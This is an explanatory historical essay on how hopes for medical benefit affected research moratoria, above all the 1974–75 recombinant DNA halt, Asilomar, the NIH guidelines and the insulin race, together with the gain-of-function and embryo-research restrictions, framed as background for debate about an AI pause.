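# How promises of medical benefit have ended or narrowed research moratoria, and what that suggests for an AI pause

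## What is a research moratorium, and how can a promise of cures weaken one?

A research moratorium is a halt to a kind of research that its backers present as temporary. Scientists sometimes adopt one voluntarily, and governments sometimes impose one by law or by withholding funding. They usually do so because they fear an accident or object to the work on moral grounds. In biomedicine, opponents usually reply that a moratorium will harm patients by delaying or preventing treatments the research would have produced. People now make a similar argument against proposals for an AI pause, meaning a halt to or cap on the development of more capable AI systems.

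Three biomedical cases show how promises of cures have been used against research moratoria. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Supporters of the work expected it to yield medicines such as insulin, and the Asilomar conference of 1975 opened the way to replacing the halt with safety rules.

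In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which here means work that may make a virus more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. Scientists who defended research on dangerous pathogens had already argued that it was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

From the 1970s onward, Congress and several administrations restricted federal funding for research on fetal tissue and human embryos. The restrictions later extended to embryonic stem cells, which come from an early embryo and can become any tissue of the body. Researchers and patients' groups hoped the research would lead to treatments for conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

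### Moratoria, bans, funding pauses and safety rules

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the physician Robert Cook-Deegan traced the word "moratorium" to finance, where it lets a debtor postpone payment. He warned the commission, which was then considering what to do about human cloning, that the word covers two different things. One is a real suspension, which lasts while people find something out or draw something up. His classic example is the recombinant DNA halt, when scientists held back while they devised guidelines. He called the other "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and his example was Congress's restrictions on embryo and fetal research. Their wording was temporary only because the laws that fund and authorize the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are temporary, and he judged the intent to be plainly permanent.

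Intent is hard to observe, so it helps to have a test based only on the policy's text. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) define a moratorium as the suspension of an otherwise permitted activity, either for a fixed term or until a named event, so they consider an open-ended moratorium a contradiction in terms.

The two tests can give different results. In the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), ten of seventeen members recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning human embryos for medical research, together with a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. The moratorium would lapse unless Congress acted, so it easily passes the textual test. But when the members gave their views on research cloning alone, seven would have permitted it, three favored a moratorium and seven favored a ban. So most of the ten who backed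 the moratorium almost certainly wanted a ban and accepted four years as a step toward one.

A halt that lasts until some event occurs has a different weakness, since the event may never occur. Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist who voted with the minority on the President's Council on Bioethics, raised this problem in a statement appended to the council's report. She argued that if research had to wait for an elaborate new regulatory body, opponents could use administrative delay to get the ban they had failed to get through legislation. Something similar had already happened to research on in vitro fertilization. Federal regulations barred funding for such research unless an Ethics Advisory Board reviewed it. The board lost its budget and closed in 1980, and successive health secretaries did not replace it. Many people called the result a de facto moratorium, though Cook-Deegan called it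 a ban.

A funding pause is narrower than either, because it halts public money for a kind of research but leaves privately funded work legal. The council majority wanted its moratorium to bind companies and private clinics for this reason. American policy on dangerous pathogens has the same gap. Gerald Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, found that the federal policies he reviewed apply only to government-funded research. Covering private work would take new legislation, or new regulations under an existing law.

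Safety rules allow research to continue under certain conditions. For recombinant DNA, the main condition was containment, the use of laboratory barriers or weakened organisms to keep an experiment from escaping. Rules can still be nearly as strict as a ban. For years the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee said it "will not at present entertain proposals" for heritable changes to human genes. Germany made such changes a crime. Both policies stopped the work, but the American committee could reverse its policy after a public announcement, while the German parliament would have had to change the law.

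Writers on the subject often use these words interchangeably. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, for example, calls the voluntary recombinant DNA halt a "ban". The label is a less useful guide than what happens if nobody acts, since a fixed-term moratorium would then end while a halt that awaits new rules would continue.

### What a delayed treatment costs

Opportunity cost is the benefit that a choice gives up. For a research moratorium, that benefit is the treatments that the halt delays or prevents. The philosopher Julian Savulescu gives the example of a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If a halt delays the cure by one year, 100,000 people die whom the cure would have saved. He writes that the delay causes these deaths even though nobody can identify the people who die because of it.

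The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the research would have led to a cure. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, examined 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Of those first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomized trial and 5% had won regulatory approval. The median time from first animal study to approval was ten years, but that figure is imprecise because only 14 of the 367 therapies had been approved. An older study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), found a similar rate starting from an earlier stage of research. It followed 101 articles published in leading journals from 1979 to 1983 that explicitly mentioned a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomized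 trial, 19 had at least one favorable trial and five were licensed.

With a 5% chance of success, the expected number of deaths from delaying one candidate therapy by a year falls from 100,000 to 5,000, and most of those deaths would occur roughly a decade later. That is still a large number, and it rises when a halt covers a whole field. If a halt stops twenty candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming the cure, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the expected deaths from a year's delay rise to roughly 64,000. Real candidates tend to fail for shared reasons, so 64% is too high, but 5% is too low for a field. The expected number of deaths therefore depends heavily on whether the halt blocks every route to the treatment or only one of several.

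In *The moral imperative for bioethics*, a 2015 newspaper article, the psychologist Steven Pinker made a general case against moratoria. He wrote that bioethicists should "get out of the way" of research, because even a one-year delay to an effective treatment could mean death or disability for millions. He added that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on distant harms will probably do more damage than good. But promised cures are predictions too. Pinker himself lists several that disappointed, among them interferon and angiogenesis inhibitors as cancer cures, and he grants that ignorance of the future "cuts both ways". Savulescu, who largely agrees with him, concedes that stem-cell research had not yet produced lifesaving cures, but argues that medical research as a whole has saved millions of lives even though some lines of research fail. This is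 a good reason to fund medical research in general, but a much weaker guide to what would be lost by halting one kind of experiment.

Blackburn also made an objection that does not depend on the odds of a cure. People who support a moratorium often want more information before they decide, and she argued that only the halted research could provide it. Animal models differ from human disease in specific ways, and embryos left over from fertility treatment would not carry the disease genes that researchers most wanted to study. The council majority replied that the promise of research cloning was "for now purely speculative", and that four years of work on animals and adult stem cells could show whether anyone needed cloned embryos at all. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether evidence from outside the halted field could answer the question that had led to the halt. Such evidence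 can often settle a safety concern, because other experiments can measure the hazard, but it can't settle a moral objection. Cook-Deegan observed that scientists could test the risks of recombinant DNA, whereas the dispute over fetal research was about the moral standing of the fetus, which no experiment can determine.

### Five ways a restriction weakens

A moratorium ends most simply when whoever imposed it lifts it, as Congress did in 1993 with a ban on funding fetal research. Lifting a moratorium is visible and easy to date, but also easy to reverse. Within three years, Congress had put a new funding ban into an annual spending law.

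Replacing a moratorium with rules is less of a defeat for the people who wanted the halt, because the work resumes under review or containment that did not exist before. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended this way.

Some restrictions stay in force but allow certain work through exemptions or exceptions. An exemption leaves out a category of work, such as vaccine production, from the start. A case-by-case exception permits a single project that the restriction would otherwise stop. The 2014 funding pause, for instance, let agency heads continue work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". A medical argument is well suited to securing either one, because its advocates need to defend only one project or category and don't have to address the general fear behind the restriction.

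Officials can narrow a moratorium by definition, ruling that a project falls outside its wording. The NIH did this for a coronavirus research grant during the 2014 pause. The medical motive is easier to see in an example from Cook-Deegan's paper. In 1995 Donald Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a way for a woman with mitochondrial disease, which children inherit only from their mothers, to have a healthy child of her own. Doctors would replace the nucleus of a donor's egg with the nucleus of hers, then fertilize the egg. A daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable, and most bans on heritable changes would cover it. But the procedure uses no recombinant DNA, so the American committee had no automatic claim to review it. Cook-Deegan thought that the moral risk was slight and the benefit to the couple clear, but that German law very likely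 made the procedure a crime. Where a moratorium's wording is loose or a committee can revise it, one sympathetic case may be enough to narrow it.

Researchers can also get around a restriction while it remains in place, by using private money or by moving somewhere with looser rules. When federal funding for in vitro fertilization research stopped, the work moved to clinics funded by fees and donations. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment observed that the government had thereby lost its most direct means of influencing the field. Kaan and colleagues expect researchers to drift toward permissive jurisdictions, citing embryonic stem-cell research as a precedent. The majority of the President's Council on Bioethics doubted that many scientists would leave, and pointed out that Michigan and Germany had banned all human cloning and still had thriving biotechnology industries.

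Researchers cannot always escape restrictions by going abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two people with thalassemia, a blood disease. He treated some of their blood cells with recombinant DNA and put the cells back, working in Israel and then Italy while his university's review board was still considering his proposal. He had earlier tried to get around the biosafety committee by promising to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cline said that he had acted in his patients' interests. But American rules applied to researchers at federally funded institutions wherever they worked, and he gave up his department chair and lost several grants.

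### How to tell whether the medical argument caused a change

A restriction that weakens soon after someone promises cures may have weakened for other reasons. Four kinds of evidence help show whether the promise contributed.

A promise of cures counts for more if it came from the officials who made the decision, or from people who influenced them, than if it appeared in a newspaper. The timing also matters, because a treatment that arrived after the decision cannot have caused it, although the expectation of one can. The best single piece of evidence is whether the statute, order, guideline or committee report behind the decision gives benefit to patients as a reason. Such documents can also show that the argument failed. For example, the council majority answered the claim that a moratorium would cut off urgent research and still recommended one.

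Moratoria can also end or narrow for reasons other than promised cures, mainly new safety evidence, fear of legislation, commercial interest and a change of government, and several of these can be present together. Cook-Deegan lists several reasons why the push for a federal law on recombinant DNA faded in the late 1970s, including a growing consensus that accidental hazards were low, a lobbying campaign by scientists, and the cloning of the first genes, among them the insulin gene, which shifted attention from risks to benefits. The sequence of events alone can't show how much each contributed.

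Even a document that cites patients is imperfect evidence of motive, because officials have good reason to put the most respectable motive first. Commercial interest is particularly hard to separate from the medical argument, since a company that hopes to sell a drug will talk about the people who need it. Its involvement can also make the promise more credible. In the 2003 study of 101 promising technologies, those with an industry author moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as those without one. A change of government is easier to check for. If the winning side pledged to drop the restriction before any new medical result appeared, the election explains the timing better than the science does, though hopes for a cure may still have shaped the pledge.

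## Did promised medicines end the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75?

Promised medicines mostly did not end the moratorium. Several of the scientists who called for it in July 1974 already knew that bacteria carrying human genes might make insulin, and they asked for the halt anyway. Seven months later, at the Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work. They had settled on containment rules and feared that outsiders would write the rules if they didn't. Hopes for new medicines mattered mainly because they made a permanent halt unattractive.

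### From Berg's experiment to the call for a halt

The dispute began with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use it to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy SV40 genes in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan in a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might cause cancer in people, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recount in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* He telephoned Berg. After consulting other scientists, Berg decided that autumn to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria.

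Hopes for medicines came before this worry. In 1969 Peter Lobban, another Stanford student, proposed using bacteria to mass-produce human hormones, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Mertz took on the SV40 project partly because it might help cancer research.

The opportunity-cost argument also came up early, in January 1973, at Berg's first Asilomar meeting, which was about the hazards of tumor viruses. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned there that safety costs would slow cancer research. If five or ten people died, Black said, that "might be a small price for the number of lives" saved. James Watson replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the experiments.

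The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They had used an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces of DNA cut with it can join. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. In what appears to be a draft of the request, Singer and Söll (1973), who chaired the meeting, mentioned only hazards. In the version that *Science* published that September, they added that the experiments might help with human health problems.

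The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Time's 1977 cover story *DOOMSDAY* reports that Berg was shocked that some of them planned the kind of tumor-virus experiment he had given up. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg later recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder saying that if they had any guts, "we'd tell people not to do these experiments".

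### What the Berg letter deferred

They did so in a letter to *Science* on July 26, 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- Type 1 was the construction of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that those strains did not already have. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
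- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

They were less strict about a third kind of work. They said plans to join animal DNA to plasmids, or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, should be "carefully weighed" and not undertaken lightly, because many animal cells contain DNA sequences in common with tumor viruses.

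The Berg letter called for care in experiments with animal DNA, which would have included copying the human insulin gene in bacteria, but it did not ask anyone to stop them. Anyone who wanted to object on behalf of diabetics therefore could not cite a treatment that the letter had blocked. The halt may have been broader in practice than on paper, since Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes research around the world as officially or unofficially paused until the next meeting.

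The signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen. The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. Either condition could have taken years to meet, but the signatories also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which served as a deadline. Watson had suggested the meeting, and Distillations reports that he saw it as a way to limit the delay. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

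### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, roughly 90 of them American, met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, with 16 journalists watching. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, later reconstructed the meeting from tapes, archives and interviews. He reports that David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organizers, opened it by telling participants that they would consider the balance of risks and benefits, but that hazards were a more important subject for the meeting than either the benefits or the biology itself. Baltimore also told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

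The organizers had asked participants to play down the benefits. Some scientists already thought the results did not justify the enthusiasm. The previous July, Kenneth Murray, a molecular biologist in Edinburgh, had ended a note in *Nature* with a newspaper's advice not to "oversell the social benefits" of the new experiments.

Three working groups brought recommendations. The plasmid group, led by Richard Novick, proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, which several listeners disliked. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, worried that the recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which members of the group had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted to having too little experience. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, then reversed his position and called for an end to the moratorium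 without the kind of restrictions the plasmid group wanted. Maxine Singer, another organizer, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Nobody had yet produced much new evidence about the hazards.

Only the animal-virus group opened its report with benefits. It affirmed the "many potential scientific and social benefits" of the work and recommended that most experiments resume under existing federal rules for moderate-risk tumor viruses. One member, the virologist Andrew Lewis, refused to sign. He wanted experiments with animal-virus DNA to wait for theoretically safe vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into a cell). A day later the group unanimously issued a stricter, amended report, which called for both physical and biological containment when researchers put viral or animal DNA into bacteria.

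A third group, under Donald Brown, dealt with DNA from animals and other complex organisms. It put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers copy random pieces of an entire genome, in its highest hazard class. This dismayed the people who wanted to do them, because few laboratories had the facilities this class required.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, proposed a way to restart the research. He asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard at all, then led a session on biological containment. If researchers used weakened bacteria and vectors, an escape would do much less harm, and fewer experiments would need scarce high-security rooms. The idea was not entirely new, but it gave those who wanted to resume work something to build. One group worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer virus vector on paper.

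On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of experiments against the benefits, which he called "a social decision, as is the judgment on benefit itself". His colleague Roger Dworkin explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and said that even the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. Berg later said that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". According to Fredrickson, the scientists became more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

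The organizers wrote a provisional statement overnight, and on the last morning Berg had until noon to get it approved. He wanted to avoid formal votes, but Brenner proposed testing one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands. The hard arguments came afterwards, over which experiments needed which level of containment, and were still going when the lunch bell rang and Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, among them Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Fredrickson does not give every dissenter's reasons, but nothing he reports suggests that any of them voted no to prolong the moratorium. The next day an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories,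 and formal guidelines followed in 1976.

### Why the moratorium ended

The organizers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should proceed if researchers used adequate biological and physical barriers. They set four levels of containment. The lowest required ordinary good practice, such as lab coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of exhaust air. Researchers would match the level to the estimated risk and revise it as they learned more.

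Medicine plays almost no part in this reasoning. The organizers noted that the technique had no practical application yet and added only that there was "every reason to believe" it would prove useful. They named no disease it might treat. They mentioned medicine alongside industry and agriculture as fields where large-scale use might later cause serious problems.

The changes to the rules point the same way:

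| Experiment | July 1974 letter | Asilomar statement |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate or high containment if it extends the resistance of established human pathogens |
| Copying toxin genes | Defer if the strain lacks them | Defer |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Moderate containment, usually with weakened bacteria and vectors |
| Joining human or other mammalian DNA to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Moderate containment, with weakened bacteria and vectors |
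| Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make harmful products | No rule | Defer |

In July 1974, a researcher who wanted to copy the human insulin gene only had to consider the experiment carefully first. After Asilomar, the researcher would normally have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria that were still under development. Berg and colleagues allowed lighter rules for purified, non-toxic DNA with a known function, but they counted as toxic anything that might upset normal metabolism if bacteria produced it inside the body. Insulin arguably fits that description. So, on paper, the end of the moratorium made the most publicized medical use of the technique harder. If promised medicines had driven the decision, one would expect it to include at least an exemption for hormones, which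 it did not.

Containment explains the decision better than promised medicines do. The Berg letter had named two conditions for resuming, and the scientists had made little progress on the first, a better evaluation of the hazards. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the organizers still wrote that they knew little about how such strains survived outside the laboratory. They relied on the second condition, a way to stop the molecules from spreading. This partly meant trusting a forecast that suitable bacteria and vectors would become available "in the near future", so a promise of safer bacteria helped to end the moratorium.

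Fear of outside control is harder to weigh. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists legal liability, future legislation and commercial involvement among the factors that seemed to matter. But fear of legislation cannot by itself explain why the scientists resumed, because a longer pause might have reassured legislators just as well. It better explains why quarrelling participants accepted detailed rules in a single morning, even though many disliked them. Without an agreement, they would have had no clear basis for restarting and little claim to regulate themselves.

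### The evidence for medical and commercial motives

The best case that promised medicines ended the moratorium starts two months before the Berg letter. By then John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Stanford University Medical Center's *1974 Press Release* (1974), dated May 20, announced that the new technique might get bacteria to make insulin or antibiotics, and might possibly correct some hereditary defects. In the release, Lederberg predicted that the technique "may completely change the pharmaceutical industry's approach" to such products. The same day, the *New York Times* story "Gene Transplants Seen Helping Farmers and Doctors" described bacteria growing large supplies of insulin for diabetics. Science News' *Animal Genes Transplanted to Bacteria* (1974) repeated the hope of correcting genetic defects.

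Commercial interest followed quickly. Yi reports that Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, saw the *Times* article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen filed an invention disclosure in June 1974, a month before his and Boyer's names appeared on the Berg letter. Stanford applied for the patent in November, while the moratorium was in force. Boyer was already considering producing human insulin.

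This shows that medical and commercial hopes existed before Asilomar, but the timing suggests they didn't cause its outcome. The publicity came before the halt and didn't prevent it. Baltimore had told the *Times* reporter about the frog experiment but still signed the Berg letter. Yi argues that the experiment helped bring about the moratorium, because if bacteria could copy a useful animal gene, they could presumably copy a dangerous one too.

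The patent is also weak evidence about the vote. Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the safety discussions, and according to Yi most researchers in the field did not learn of it before or during the conference. When Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments, asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it. The patent can't have persuaded people who didn't know about it, though it may have influenced the few who did. Cohen and Lederberg, whose names had appeared in the May publicity, both voted against the statement.

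Expected benefits probably still had an influence, even though discussion of them was muted. Organizers have little reason to mute a theme unless they expect people to raise it, and Distillations reports that participants talked about insulin, gene therapy and crops that could make their own fertilizer. People who all expect a technology to be useful don't need to argue the point. That shared expectation probably explains why a permanent ban was never a serious option. Even Science for the People, an activist group that sent the conference an open letter, asked only for the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger say.

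But they also expected the new method to advance basic research. Singer recalled that biologists at the Gordon Conference had seen at once that it could answer many previously intractable questions about genes. Most of the scientists at Asilomar did basic research and wanted to use the technique on their own problems, so they would probably have wanted to resume using it even if nobody had mentioned medical benefits such as insulin.

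## How did insulin and other hormones help defeat legislation and loosen the rules after 1975?

Hormones gave scientists a good argument against a federal law on recombinant DNA, but they did not defeat the legislation by themselves. The main Senate bill had already stalled by November 1977, when scientists announced that bacteria had made a human hormone. A House bill cleared two committees after the announcement and then stalled too. The NIH began to loosen its safety rules in late 1978, mostly because experts had come to think the usual laboratory bacteria were harmless. Researchers and drug companies also wanted looser rules, which may have affected how much evidence officials demanded.

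### The 1976 guidelines and the Cambridge moratorium

The NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, to replace the interim rules it had taken from Asilomar. They still combined physical and biological containment but described each level in more detail. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) compares the lowest physical level, P1, to a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory. At P4, researchers worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

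The biological levels depended on the bacteria. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the bacteria further, for example by making them sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to send data on how well the bacteria survived to the NIH. The guidelines set a minimum physical and biological level for each kind of experiment and prohibited some experiments.

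These rules were stricter than Asilomar's, as the government acknowledged in a Federal Register notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The House Committee on Science and Technology's record of its 1977 hearings, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, includes a talk by Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organizers. She said some researchers had destroyed material they had made in accordance with the Asilomar recommendations, because the new rules prohibited it. Others could not do permitted experiments because they lacked the right laboratory or because the NIH had not yet certified suitable bacteria. Singer found the delay frustrating but useful, since it gave people time to evaluate the hazards.

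The guidelines were mandatory only for researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies chose to follow them, though no law required them to. The guidelines also had no procedure for revision. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writes that within six months they clearly needed revision, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. He thought the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen.

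Some people who lived near the laboratories thought the guidelines were too weak. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a debate that October, published in The Harvard Crimson as *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976), a Harvard biologist doubted that anyone could enforce the rules. The biologist said that every level of containment required insect control, but that the biologist's own building was full of ants nobody could get rid of.

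The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed in February. So Cambridge, like Asilomar, replaced a moratorium with containment rules. Nobody had yet copied the gene for a mammalian hormone, so bacterial insulin could have swayed the board only as a hope.

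### The bills in Congress

That same February, Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced the first federal bills to regulate the research. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in that two-year Congress, while Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) reports that the bills ranged from licensing requirements for researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete.

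Many people who wanted a law did not want to stop the research. A committee of federal agencies recommended one mainly so that the NIH rules would also cover private companies, and Singer too saw an "urgent need" to extend them. The committee's ideas became an administration bill, S. 1217, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced on April 1, 1977, and then radically revised. Supporters of federal regulation also disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge, and Talbot reports disagreement over several other provisions.

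Scientists began to organize against the bills before they could cite a hormone as a benefit of their research. On February 23 the NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Two weeks later the National Academy of Sciences held a forum where protesters sang and waved banners. According to Fredrickson, these two events ended any indifference left among scientists. Cook-Deegan writes that people at the time regarded legislation as inevitable and argued only about its content.

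Over the following months, scientists and their organizations appealed to Congress. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led much of the lobbying. He opposed the harsher bills, but Fredrickson understood him to favor reasonable legislation.

In July a Senate committee sent Kennedy's bill to the full Senate. On October 26 Robert Byrd, the majority leader, asked to put it on the part of the Senate calendar reserved for tabled business, and the Senate never took it up.

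### The insulin race and the breach in San Francisco

Meanwhile, a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing to copy the insulin gene before Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and another at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. The researchers competed day by day, while the NIH's advisory committee met about four times a year.

The UCSF group wanted to use pBR322, a plasmid that two researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory had designed. It made gene copying much easier, and its designers thought it less likely than older plasmids to pass from one bacterium to another. The advisory committee approved it provisionally in January 1977, but nobody was allowed to use it until the NIH director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and someone there told Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had recently arrived from Germany. Ullrich started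 work, apparently unaware that approval and certification were different.

He and his colleagues learned of the mistake on February 4. They made no new copies but kept examining the existing ones until at least March 3. By then, Ullrich had confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene. William Rutter, who chaired the department, informally told an NIH deputy director about the breach, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. A month later the NIH certified pMB9, an older and less safe plasmid, and Ullrich used it to copy the gene again. Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced the result on May 23 without mentioning the breach. The NIH certified pBR322 on July 7.

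The public learned of the breach only on September 30, when the reporter Nicholas Wade described it in *Science*. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to a law if it had come out in the spring, when Congress was most inclined to act.

The best evidence about motive comes from a patent case between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the rules after February 4, and that their published data came from the uncertified plasmid. Goodman's notes show that he contacted Lilly on March 9 and met representatives of Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, on March 12. Three days later he told Genentech that there was a problem with the plasmid, and wrote "Lay low. Not approved." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued work, though Rutter had told the Senate otherwise.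 An appeals court overturned the ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable, so the case does not settle how serious the misconduct was. The evidence about motive concerns competition and money, and none of it suggests that anyone broke the rules to get insulin to diabetics sooner.

The rules also affected which method won. They generally required strict containment for DNA taken from mammals, partly because a fragment might include part of a hidden tumor virus. A gene built from chemicals contains only the sequence its makers choose, and researchers could usually copy one under lighter containment. Boyer and the City of Hope chemists, working with Genentech, used this method.

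Gilbert's group instead wanted to copy the insulin gene from human tissue, which required a P4 laboratory. In September 1978 they took their materials to one at Porton Down in England, where they found that contamination had given them the rat gene again. That same month, Genentech and City of Hope announced that bacteria had made human insulin from synthetic genes. Because the rules left one route to human insulin open, opponents could complain about delay but could not easily claim that the rules were keeping the drug from patients.

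### Somatostatin at the Senate hearings

By May 1977 the UCSF group had copied the rat insulin gene, but their bacteria did not make insulin. Later that year, Boyer and his City of Hope collaborators got bacteria to produce somatostatin, a small brain hormone. They attached an artificial gene for it to a bacterial gene, so the bacteria made one long protein with the hormone at its end. They had placed methionine, a building block of proteins, between the hormone and the rest of the protein. Cyanogen bromide cuts proteins at methionine, and somatostatin contains none, so this chemical released the hormone undamaged.

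The method also reduced the risk that bacteria would produce an active hormone inside someone's body, which had concerned the scientists at Asilomar. The long protein had no hormonal activity until someone cut it.

Scientists revealed the result in November 1977 at hearings of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Adlai Stevenson III. Time reported that the result lent "strong support" to the argument that the benefits of the research far outweighed the dangers. Until then, supporters had mostly talked about what bacteria might someday make. In March, for example, Singer had said only that some speculative applications now looked achievable.

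Kennedy's bill had stalled before these hearings opened, so the somatostatin result can't have stopped it. UCSF's announcement of the rat insulin gene in May could have helped stop the bill, but Cook-Deegan lists it as only one of several causes.

The same hearings went badly for the researchers. Stevenson questioned Rutter and Boyer in detail about the uncertified plasmid and warned them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on their colleagues. Nobody had filed the required agreement for the somatostatin work with the university's review committee. Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, left the hearing discouraged. He thought that unless a mild federal law overriding local rules was passed within six months, the NIH would have to give up on self-regulation. His reaction suggests that the new hormone had not settled the question of legislation.

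In February 1978, House members introduced another bill, H.R. 11192. Two committees had reported it by late April, but it never reached the floor.

Around this time, someone drafted a statement against legislation in the name of the scientists who had signed the Berg letter of July 1974. The draft is undated, but it was probably written between November 1977 and the summer of 1978, because its author wrote that the letter had appeared more than three years earlier and already knew about somatostatin. The draft doesn't establish who wrote it, and it is unclear whether the signatories approved it or whether anyone sent it to Congress. It shows how scientists planned to argue, but not what persuaded legislators.

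The draft first argued that researchers had carried out more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm, and that experts agreed almost unanimously that K-12 could not colonize a healthy gut or become infectious through the addition of foreign DNA. It then said that the genes for insulin, growth hormone and somatostatin were now "realities, not predictions", and that similar advances with vaccines and other proteins would follow. It concluded that a special law would add little safety while creating a costly bureaucracy and inhibiting medical research.

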